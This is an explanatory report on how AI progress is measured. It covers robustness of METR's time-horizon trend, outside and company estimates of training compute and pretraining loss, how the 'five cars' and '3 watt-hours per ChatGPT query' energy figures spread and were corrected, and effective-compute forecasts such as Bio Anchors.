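The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. As with badly placed trial runs in scaling studies, a constant error changes only the level of the trend line, but an error that grew with task length would change its slope. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

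*WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of machine learning tasks and found a similar doubling time of 4.8 months, but gave GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, four times METR's figure. Changing the definition of the horizon does alter the doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

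A close fit to past horizons also does not determine what comes next. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the January 2026 data. All four fit equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Even a correct trend on these tests may not carry over to ordinary work. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with those from OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff used AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would change the trend's level but not its growth rate. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations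 implied. This record covers only four months at one company, about one doubling time on METR's trend.

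## Company disclosures against outside estimates of training compute

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute when it released the model in 2023. Anthropic and Google have mostly kept theirs private too, so outsiders have to estimate the figures. In December 2026 Anthropic said that estimates for its models had typically been too high, and one estimator then cut his figure for a group of Claude models by a factor of four.

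### How outsiders estimate compute

The most direct method counts chips:

C = chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying a run's chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. This method works best when a company has announced the size of its data centre, though outsiders still have to guess how many of the chips the run used. If they know only what the run cost, they can divide that by the price of a chip-hour to get the chip-hours.

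Outside estimators can also infer a model's size from its price and serving speed. A model that is cheap or fast to run cannot have very many active parameters, because the computation and memory traffic for each token grow with their number. To get from the number of active parameters, N, to training compute, estimators assume a ratio of r training tokens per active parameter, which turns 6 × N × D into 6 × r × N². Because N is squared, an estimate of N that is 1.4 times too large roughly doubles the estimated compute.

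Benchmark scores are the least direct evidence of training compute. Epoch AI relates scores on its index to known training compute, so anyone can use a model's score to estimate an unknown figure. Record-setting models gain about 0.6 units a year on the index. With Ho and colleagues' value of 0.168 for the return on compute, that gain would take about 36 times as much compute if methods did not improve, but only six times as much if they improved at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good answers, makes estimates harder still because it can raise scores a great deal without a matching rise in total compute.

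### One estimate and its margin of error

Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong commenter who lowered his guess at the size of Claude Opus 4.x, had also estimated its initial training compute. He put it at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 8-bit arithmetic and equated that to about 50,000 H100s. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so a 90-day run (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40% of peak speed gives almost exactly his total:

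50,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10²⁶

The 90 days and the 40% are illustrative but ordinary assumptions. Outside estimates of the largest runs usually assume three to four months (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). The table shows what happens if the number of chips could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the other two inputs by a factor of 1.5.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
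|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 60 | 90 | 135 |
| Utilisation | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| Total in 8-bit FLOPs | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20, but three independent guesses are rarely all wrong in the same direction. The usual method of combining them adds the squares of the logarithms of their error factors and takes the square root, which gives a factor of about 2.5 either way, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 7.6 × 10²⁶.

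That range still assumes 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 runs at half the speed in 16-bit, so if Anthropic trained in 16-bit, the range halves to 6 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁶. An outsider who doesn't know the number format therefore can't say whether the model took more or less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Estimating several models doesn't help much, because the estimator tends to reuse the same assumptions and repeat the same mistake.

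### Anthropic's corrections

In February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, grouped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with xAI's Grok 3 as a new generation of models in a newsletter post. Anthropic then contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Mollick added this to the post.

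The cost allows a rough check. At $2 an hour for an H100, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOPs would have cost about $140 million, so Anthropic's two statements are consistent. Neither statement specifies whether the cost included experiments, failed runs or reinforcement learning.

The broader correction came on 4 December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, who had both worked on the 2020 scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and many took considerably less. McCandlish made the same point on X and said that people usually overestimate the compute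 behind Anthropic's models. He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN reported on LessWrong.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better methods, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10²⁶ FLOPs, a compute threshold in several laws. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's compute can therefore grow quickly while its individual training runs stay fairly small.

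### How one forecaster revised his figures

Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs was at least three times too high if Opus 4.x was among the models that Anthropic meant. In his reply to backslashN, he worked out what would have to change if the true figure were four times lower. The formula 6 × r × N² reproduces both of his totals:

- Before: 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10¹¹)² = 3.0 × 10²⁶
- After: 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10¹¹)² = 7.3 × 10²⁵

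Halving the ratio of tokens to active parameters accounts for a factor of two in the fourfold cut, and the smaller model accounts for almost all the rest. Nesov had matched his old estimate to Anthropic's prices, assuming that its chips reached 60–70% of their top speed when serving users. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so at the same prices Anthropic's profit margin would look too high unless the chips were less efficient than that. If he had halved the model's size and left the ratio alone, he would have had to lower the figure to about 30%. He settled on about 40%, combined with the lower ratio and training in 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. His estimate of the chips needed fell from 50,000 H100s to about 25,000.

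Several of these assumptions changed at once, and Anthropic's statement can't be used to check them separately. A different combination of smaller model, lower ratio and lower efficiency would fit the statement equally well. The revised figure is therefore more likely to be right about total compute than about the model's size.

He did not lower all of his estimates. The word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and he thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. He guessed that the models below 10²⁶ included Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. He also cut his forecast for Anthropic's next large run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs in 8-bit arithmetic to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit.

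### The published loss curves

On 22 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed a different kind of internal figure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on this loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response.

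Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity, the term used in OpenAI's chart, is the same quantity as loss in nats. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, so the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

METR fitted a line with one break to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

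The sevenfold figure depends as much on the slow early years as on the fast recent months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the sevenfold figure reflects one company's recovery, which should not be expected to continue at that rate.

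Anthropic's curve gives some support to this view. The losses that 机器之心 read from it fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 0.018 a year. They fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model in November, about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. These rates use only the end points of each period, and METR found Anthropic's speed-up less clear than OpenAI's.

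### Why the curves are hard to compare

Anthropic's prediction losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence about whose models are better, because the companies used different data and some text is easier to predict. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase. Mowshowitz notes that this sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

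Token size matters too, because the loss is an average per token. If a model's prediction errors on a passage add up to 100 nats, the loss is 1.0 when the tokeniser splits the passage into 100 tokens and 0.77 when it splits it into 130. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total error by characters instead of tokens would remove most of this effect, and several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve, since the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it.

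Kaplan mainly objected that pretraining loss cannot measure gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
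| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. The index is also biased, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. This bias should not affect comparisons among OpenAI's models.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. OpenAI's loss started falling faster in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break at that point. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested in a 5 December note that models also differ in how well they use long answers. They hypothesized that progress on that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves, and that the mix of the two kinds of progress at OpenAI has changed over time. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

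### What disclosure can settle

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a developer can build a frontier model with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Outsiders could not have established this, because their error range was wider than the gap they were trying to measure. But Anthropic gave no total for any model and did not list the models below that threshold, so nobody can put the correct figures into a data set.

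It also did not publish its accounting method. An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit one each count as one FLOP but take different amounts of chip time. Nesov thinks both companies often resume pretraining from an earlier model, in which case the total depends on whether it includes the earlier run. The total would also be higher if it included the compute used to generate synthetic training text, or to train a larger model whose output the smaller one learned from.

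The loss curves don't reveal training compute because they plot loss by date. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. Without that, the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with very different increases in compute. If the 2020 exponent of 0.050 held for OpenAI's code and nothing else had improved, the drop would have taken about 30 times as much compute. With better methods and data, it could have taken far less.

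The companies also have a stake in which figures people trust, and they choose which ones to release and when. OpenAI proposed loss as a shared measure, and Anthropic, whose tokeniser makes its loss look lower, argued against relying on it. Anthropic had also been asking since June 2026 for laws to cover developers at 10²⁵ FLOPs instead of 10²⁶, and its disclosure supports that request. These interests don't make the figures false, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors.

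Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. These evaluators could check the training compute totals directly, but might not be allowed to publish them. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment by saying that the redacted details could speed up other developers.

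## Citation and media studies of energy and carbon figures

Because developers keep their training compute secret, outsiders also have to estimate models' electricity use and carbon emissions. One famous estimate was that training a model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. Another was that a question to ChatGPT uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Researchers have corrected both, but people still repeat the original figures.

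### The design search behind the five cars

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language models. They ran each model for up to a day, measured the power it drew, and multiplied this by the training time its developers had reported. They added 58% for cooling and other overheads, the 2018 average for data centres, and converted the electricity into emissions at the US average rate. They reported the results in carbon dioxide equivalent, which includes other greenhouse gases.

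By this method, training the larger version of the original Transformer, with 213 million parameters, emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. The next line of the same table gave 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to find a variant called the Evolved Transformer. An average American car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel, so the search emitted about as much as five cars, and training the Transformer once emitted less than a six-hundredth of one car's total.

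News reports soon dropped the distinction. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the spread to a tweet by one of the 2019 authors that showed the table. An *MIT Technology Review* headline then applied the five-car figure to "a single AI model". Slashdot's summary of that article, *Training a Single AI Model Can Emit As Much Carbon*, presented the 626,000 pounds as the result of training common large models. In *It takes a lot of energy for machines to learn*, published in The Conversation, apparently in December 2020, an AI researcher gave five cars as an estimate for training "an AI model". The server maker Supermicro used the claim in the title of an undated marketing page, *Did you know, training a single AI model can emit as much*.

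By 2022, more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study for the emissions of machine learning, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Some academic authors also treated the architecture search as a single training run, and so believed that training the Evolved Transformer had used over 2 million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. An *IEEE Spectrum* article that drew on the 2019 study predicted that a future model would cost $100 billion to train and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

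### What the search emitted

In April 2021, 22 months after the original estimate, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than first estimated. Most of them worked at Google, and the group included everyone who had written the paper on the search, so they knew which chips it had used and for how long.

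| Correction | Factor | Emissions after it |
|---|---|---|
| None (2019 estimate) | | 284 tonnes |
| The search trained a smaller version of the Transformer | 2.3 | 122 tonnes |
| Each training step used an eighth as much text | 8 | 15 tonnes |
| Google's chips did more work per watt than the assumed GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 tonnes |
| Google's data centre had an overhead of 10%, not 58% | 1.4 | 3.2 tonnes |

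The Google researchers had run the search on a small stand-in task to save time and money, and scaled up only the best designs, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed that it tested every candidate at full size. The Google researchers acknowledged that their original paper had scattered the details of the search over several subsections, which made the emissions hard for outsiders to work out.

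Google had an interest in a low number, and nobody outside the company can check its power measurements. However, the first two corrections follow from the published description of the search. Together they would reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15 tonnes, even if Google's hardware were no better than average.

Even the 3.2 tonnes is for a search that Google ran once. In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues calculated that training the Evolved Transformer itself takes 120 chip-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes that some papers had attributed to it. The 2.4 kilograms accounts for clean electricity that Google bought for its Iowa data centre. Without that adjustment, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kilograms, which lowers the factor to about 20,000. Google also used the new design to train a chatbot called Meena, which saved 48.5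 tonnes compared with the older design, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

Strubell suggested improvements to the 2021 paper and later co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*. Its section on the five-car figure explains that the estimate was for a search, but leaves out the 88-fold overestimate.

### When five cars became too few

The 2021 paper that cut the estimate for the search also estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the old figure of 284 tonnes for the search. Estimates for later models are much higher. The table shows estimates collected by Luccioni and colleagues, converted into cars using the 2019 study's figure of 57 tonnes per car.

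| Model | Emissions from training | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 20M, a very small open model | 0.3 tonnes | 0.005 |
| GPT-3 | 552 tonnes | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,354 tonnes | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 tonnes | 156 |

The five-car figure is about 3,000 times too high for the original Transformer, even by the 2019 study's table, and about 30 times too low for Llama 3.1 405B. No single number could replace it, because training emissions vary by a factor of almost 30,000 across the models in Luccioni and colleagues' full list. Part of that variation comes from differences in electricity supply. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 520 megawatt-hours to train, 40% as much as GPT-3, but emitted 30 tonnes, about a twentieth of GPT-3's emissions, because it was trained on low-carbon French electricity.

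Google researchers predicted in 2022 that total emissions from training would level off and then shrink within the decade if the whole field adopted efficient models, chips and data centres. Other researchers published *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* in 2025.

### Where the 3 watt-hours came from

A watt-hour is the energy a 1-watt device uses in an hour, so 3 watt-hours would run a 10-watt light bulb for 18 minutes. The estimate for ChatGPT starts from an older estimate for web search, which was itself a correction. In January 2009 the press repeated a claim that one search emitted 7 grams of carbon dioxide and used half the energy needed to boil a kettle. Google (2009) replied that an average search used 0.3 watt-hours, including the energy used to build the search index, and emitted 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide.

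In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much money as a keyword search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly (*For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*, 2023). That October, in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, de Vries (2023) applied the ratio to electricity, multiplying Google's 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten to get 3 watt-hours per exchange.

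Cost is a poor guide to electricity use because most of the money goes on chips. In de Vries's worst case, with a chatbot answering every Google search, the servers would cost $100 billion, or $33 billion a year over three years, and use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US average in the 2019 study, that electricity would cost $3.5 billion a year, about a tenth of the annual cost of the servers.

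Luccioni and colleagues trace his figure only to Hennessy's remark and the 2009 post, but he also used an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to answer 195 million requests a day. If every server drew its full 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, together they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or at most 2.9 watt-hours per request. The two results agreed closely, which must have made the figure look solid, but both had weak inputs. One used a price ratio and a 14-year-old figure for search, and the other depended on a guess about how many servers OpenAI had.

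De Vries warned against both very optimistic and very pessimistic forecasts, and gave other values besides 3 watt-hours per request. Measurements of BLOOM had given 4.0, and the worst case for Google implied 6.9 to 8.9. But the tenfold comparison was the one that spread. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, put a ChatGPT request at 2.9 watt-hours, about ten times a traditional Google query. Others quote this without de Vries's "at most", so an upper limit is now treated as an ordinary estimate. Luccioni and colleagues also list NPR and *Nature* among the outlets that used the comparison.

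### The corrections of 2025

The correction came in early 2025, about 16 months after de Vries's article, when Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical question to GPT-4o. The calculation has four steps:

- A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 10¹⁴ FLOPs.
- An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, so at full speed it would need 0.1 seconds.
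- Chips that serve users reach only about 10% of their top speed, which raises the time to one second.
- Each H100 accounts for up to 1,500 watts, including its server and cooling, and uses about 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 watt-hours.

SemiAnalysis assumed answers of 2,000 tokens and a model with 175 billion parameters. If energy is proportional to answer length and model size, Epoch AI's 500-token answers cut the estimate by a factor of 4 and its smaller model cuts it by a further factor of 1.75, a sevenfold reduction in total. Epoch AI considers answer length the main reason for the difference. Real chatbot answers averaged about 260 tokens in one large collection, so even 500 is a high estimate.

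Part of the drop also came from real progress, since by 2025 OpenAI could use newer chips and a more efficient model. The old figure was partly wrong when published and partly out of date, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the drop.

The new figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that it could range from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours under different assumptions. A question with a 10,000-token document attached would take about 2.5 watt-hours, and one with a 100,000-token document almost 40. In a small informal test, the reasoning model o1 wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o.

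The companies then published their own figures. On 10 June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison 2025). In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed the number but objected that plenty was missing. Altman did not specify which models it covered, what counted as a query, or whether it included cooling and idle servers. Google measured a median of 0.24 watt-hours for text prompts to its Gemini chatbot in 2025, according to AI Cost Lab's anonymous web page *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*

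| Source | Watt-hours | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | 0.3 | An average web search, with index building |
| De Vries, 2023 | 3 | The 2009 search figure times a ratio of costs |
| De Vries, 2023 | at most 2.9 | Estimated ChatGPT servers at full power, per request |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 | A GPT-4o text answer of 500 tokens, with data-centre overhead |
| Altman, 2025 | 0.34 | An "average query", not defined |
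| Google, 2025, in AI Cost Lab | 0.24 | The median text prompt to Gemini |

The three figures from 2025 are close, but Google's is a median and Altman's is an average. If 1% of prompts took 40 watt-hours each, they would add 0.4 watt-hours to the average and barely move the median. None of the three is a good guide to the energy used by long reasoning or by agents that work for hours. Luccioni and colleagues list measured energy use for 20 models, counting only the GPUs. The figures range from 0.00006 watt-hours per query for a tiny question-answering model to 3.4 for Command-R Plus, a large text generator. Three watt-hours per query is therefore possible for some models, but probably not for a typical ChatGPT question.

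The correction also led to a new doubtful comparison. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy* concluded in its headline that a ChatGPT query uses about as much energy as a Google search. This compares a 2025 estimate for ChatGPT with the 2009 figure for search, although Google has since added Transformer models to its search engine. Nobody making these estimates had a current figure for search, so the actual ratio remains unknown.

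### One hundred news articles

In June 2025, Luccioni and colleagues also measured how far the 3 watt-hour figure had spread. They searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption", took 100 articles published up to 11 April 2025, and classified each by the figures it gave.

| Main content on energy | Articles |
|---|---|
| 3 watt-hours per query, or ten times a Google search | 53 |
| Another precise figure for ChatGPT queries | 22 |
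| Worldwide figures for data centres | 11 |
| Other topics, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek | 8 |
| A call for caution or openness | 5 |

The first two groups make up the 75% of articles that repeated an estimate without mentioning its uncertainty or, in some cases, its source. Luccioni and colleagues think the 22 articles probably also used the 3 watt-hour figure, converted into households or light bulbs. Nine of the 100 articles also repeated the five-cars comparison. The categories add up to 99, so one article is unaccounted for.

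The sample shows how common the figure was, but not how long it kept circulating after it was corrected. Luccioni and colleagues did not split the articles by date, and Epoch AI's estimate appeared only about two months before the cut-off, so many of the articles may be older than the correction. One of the four researchers did the media analysis, and another search term might have found different articles. The count of nine for the five-cars claim probably understates its reach, because the search was for ChatGPT's energy use and the claim is about training.

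Luccioni and colleagues also investigated the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10%. They traced it to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which repeated it in a 2023 report commissioned by Google. The firm attributed the range to its experience with clients but showed no calculation extending those results to the whole world. Journalists and researchers still repeated this favorable figure, so weak figures don't spread only because they are alarming.

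"Misinformation by Omission" (2025) blames misconceptions about AI's environmental impact on a shortage of data. Among 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then fell sharply. The paper also examined the 20 most used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Those with no environmental data handled 84% of the tokens, and those whose developers had reported energy or emissions directly handled 2%.

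### How far research on retracted papers applies

Scientists rarely pass on corrections either. Only 5.4% of the citing passages in Hsiao and Schneider's study acknowledged the retraction, and 6.5% of the articles in Letrud and Hernes's study rejected the myth. These two figures and the 5% of news articles that urged caution about ChatGPT's energy use measure different things, and their similarity is probably a coincidence.

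Retraction is also a poor model for these figures. Like the 2020 scaling paper, the 2019 energy study has no formal notice, and most of it still stands, including its 192-pound emissions estimate for training the Transformer and its argument that researchers should report their computing costs. Counting citations therefore can't show how many of the 1,000 or more papers that cite it used it wrongly. It also misses many journalists, who often cite nothing. The research on retractions suggests only that, if most authors miss a formal notice, even fewer are likely to notice a correction in the appendix of another paper.

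The myth research seems closer to what has happened. In an experiment with 365 people, Klesel and Messer's *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) found that showing a model's energy use made people much more likely to choose a smaller one. Five years after the Google correction, their review of earlier work says that emissions from training "a single model" could rival those of several cars. They also quote *Misinformation by Omission*, from a passage shortly before its explanation of the misreading. Their claim is looser than "five cars" and is true of GPT-3 and many later models, but they attribute it to the early research, which had found it only for a design search.

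### Why some corrections spread

The evidence is a handful of cases and one count of news articles, so any explanation is tentative. The form of a correction probably affects whether others adopt it. Epoch AI replaced 3 watt-hours with 0.3, a number in the same unit that could be used in the same sentence, and both PC Gamer and OpenAI soon used it. The Google authors gave a figure of 3.2 tonnes for one search, which doesn't tell a journalist how much carbon training a model emits.

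A company that benefits from a correction can help it spread. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI*, a page for teachers and students, dismisses the 3 watt-hour estimate as speculative and outdated and cites Epoch AI's figure. But the five-cars claim survived even though Google had just as much reason to promote its correction, so a company's self-interest is not enough to displace an old figure.

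How much people lose by being wrong seems to matter more. Developers who trained models on too little text were wasting their own money, and the first of them followed the new ratio within 11 months. Researchers who only needed a convenient formula were still using the faulty Chinchilla constants 30 months after their correction. A reporter who writes that a query takes 3 watt-hours instead of 0.3 loses nothing, and few readers can check the figure.

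Better disclosure would help, as Luccioni and colleagues argue, but the example of web search shows that it may not be enough. In August 2019, ten years after Google's reply, a *Sunday Times* columnist wrote that the energy used by one search could power a low-energy light bulb for an hour. Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?* put the time at 108 seconds and noted that the newspaper had published a similar overestimate in 2009. The fact-checkers had to use Google's 2009 figure, and warned that searches might have become more efficient since then. Four years later, de Vries multiplied the same figure by ten.

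## Forecasts recomputed with the corrected figures

Many forecasts of powerful AI are based on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute a capability will need and how fast the supply is growing, so using an outdated growth rate gives the wrong date.

### Working out the wait

Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending all raise effective compute. Their effects multiply, so their doublings add. If hardware contributes h doublings a year, algorithms a and spending s, then a capability that needs X times today's effective compute is t years away:

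t = log₂(X) / (h + a + s)

A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute (X = 1,000) is 9.97 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years (0.40 doublings a year), the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months (0.75), and spending doubles every year (1.00), effective compute doubles 2.15 times a year and the increase takes 4.6 years. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they contribute 2.58 doublings a year and the increase takes 2.5 years.

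The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Change | Doublings a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 4.6 years |
| Hardware doubles every 5.1 years | 1.95 | 5.1 years |
| Hardware doubles every 1.7 years | 2.34 | 4.3 years |
| Algorithms halve the compute every 2.5 years | 1.80 | 5.5 years |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 3.98 | 2.5 years |
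| Spending doubles every two years | 1.65 | 6.0 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.15 | 8.7 years |
| The capability needs 100 times today's compute | 2.15 | 3.1 years |
| The capability needs 10,000 times today's compute | 2.15 | 6.2 years |

An extra doubling a year shortens the wait equally whether it comes from chips, algorithms or money. Among the measured rates, the algorithmic rate affects the forecast most because its published estimates vary most, from about 0.4 to 2.6 doublings a year, compared with about 0.2 to 0.6 for hardware. The full range around the sixfold estimate, from no saving to a 50-fold saving a year, gives waits of 7.1 to 1.4 years.

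A tenfold error in the estimate of how much compute a capability needs moves the forecast date by only a year and a half. But forecasters can disagree about that estimate by ten orders of magnitude, which moves the date by 15 years at 2.15 doublings a year. So algorithms dominate only if the forecaster knows roughly how much compute the capability needs and expects spending to keep growing.

The fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for frontier training runs already includes gains from hardware and spending, so adding hardware gains to a forecast based on that figure would count them twice.

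### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, written in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times as fast, so that the economy doubles in 2.5 years instead of 25, as she explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She estimated the compute required from several biological comparisons, including the human brain and all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Her median date for its arrival was about 2050.

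The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She estimated the gain from algorithms at about 30% a year, but it was 200% in Epoch AI's data. Measured in doublings, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which she had not modelled.

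Part of Cotra's error on algorithmic progress came from her own adjustment. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers and lengthened it to 2.5 years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined benchmarks than they would on a transformative system. That lowered the rate from 0.75 doublings a year to 0.40, compared with a later estimate of 1.58. Her adjustment caused about 30% of the error, and Hernandez and Brown's 2020 measurement caused the rest. Astral Codex Ten argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target with little room left for improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale fits that explanation.

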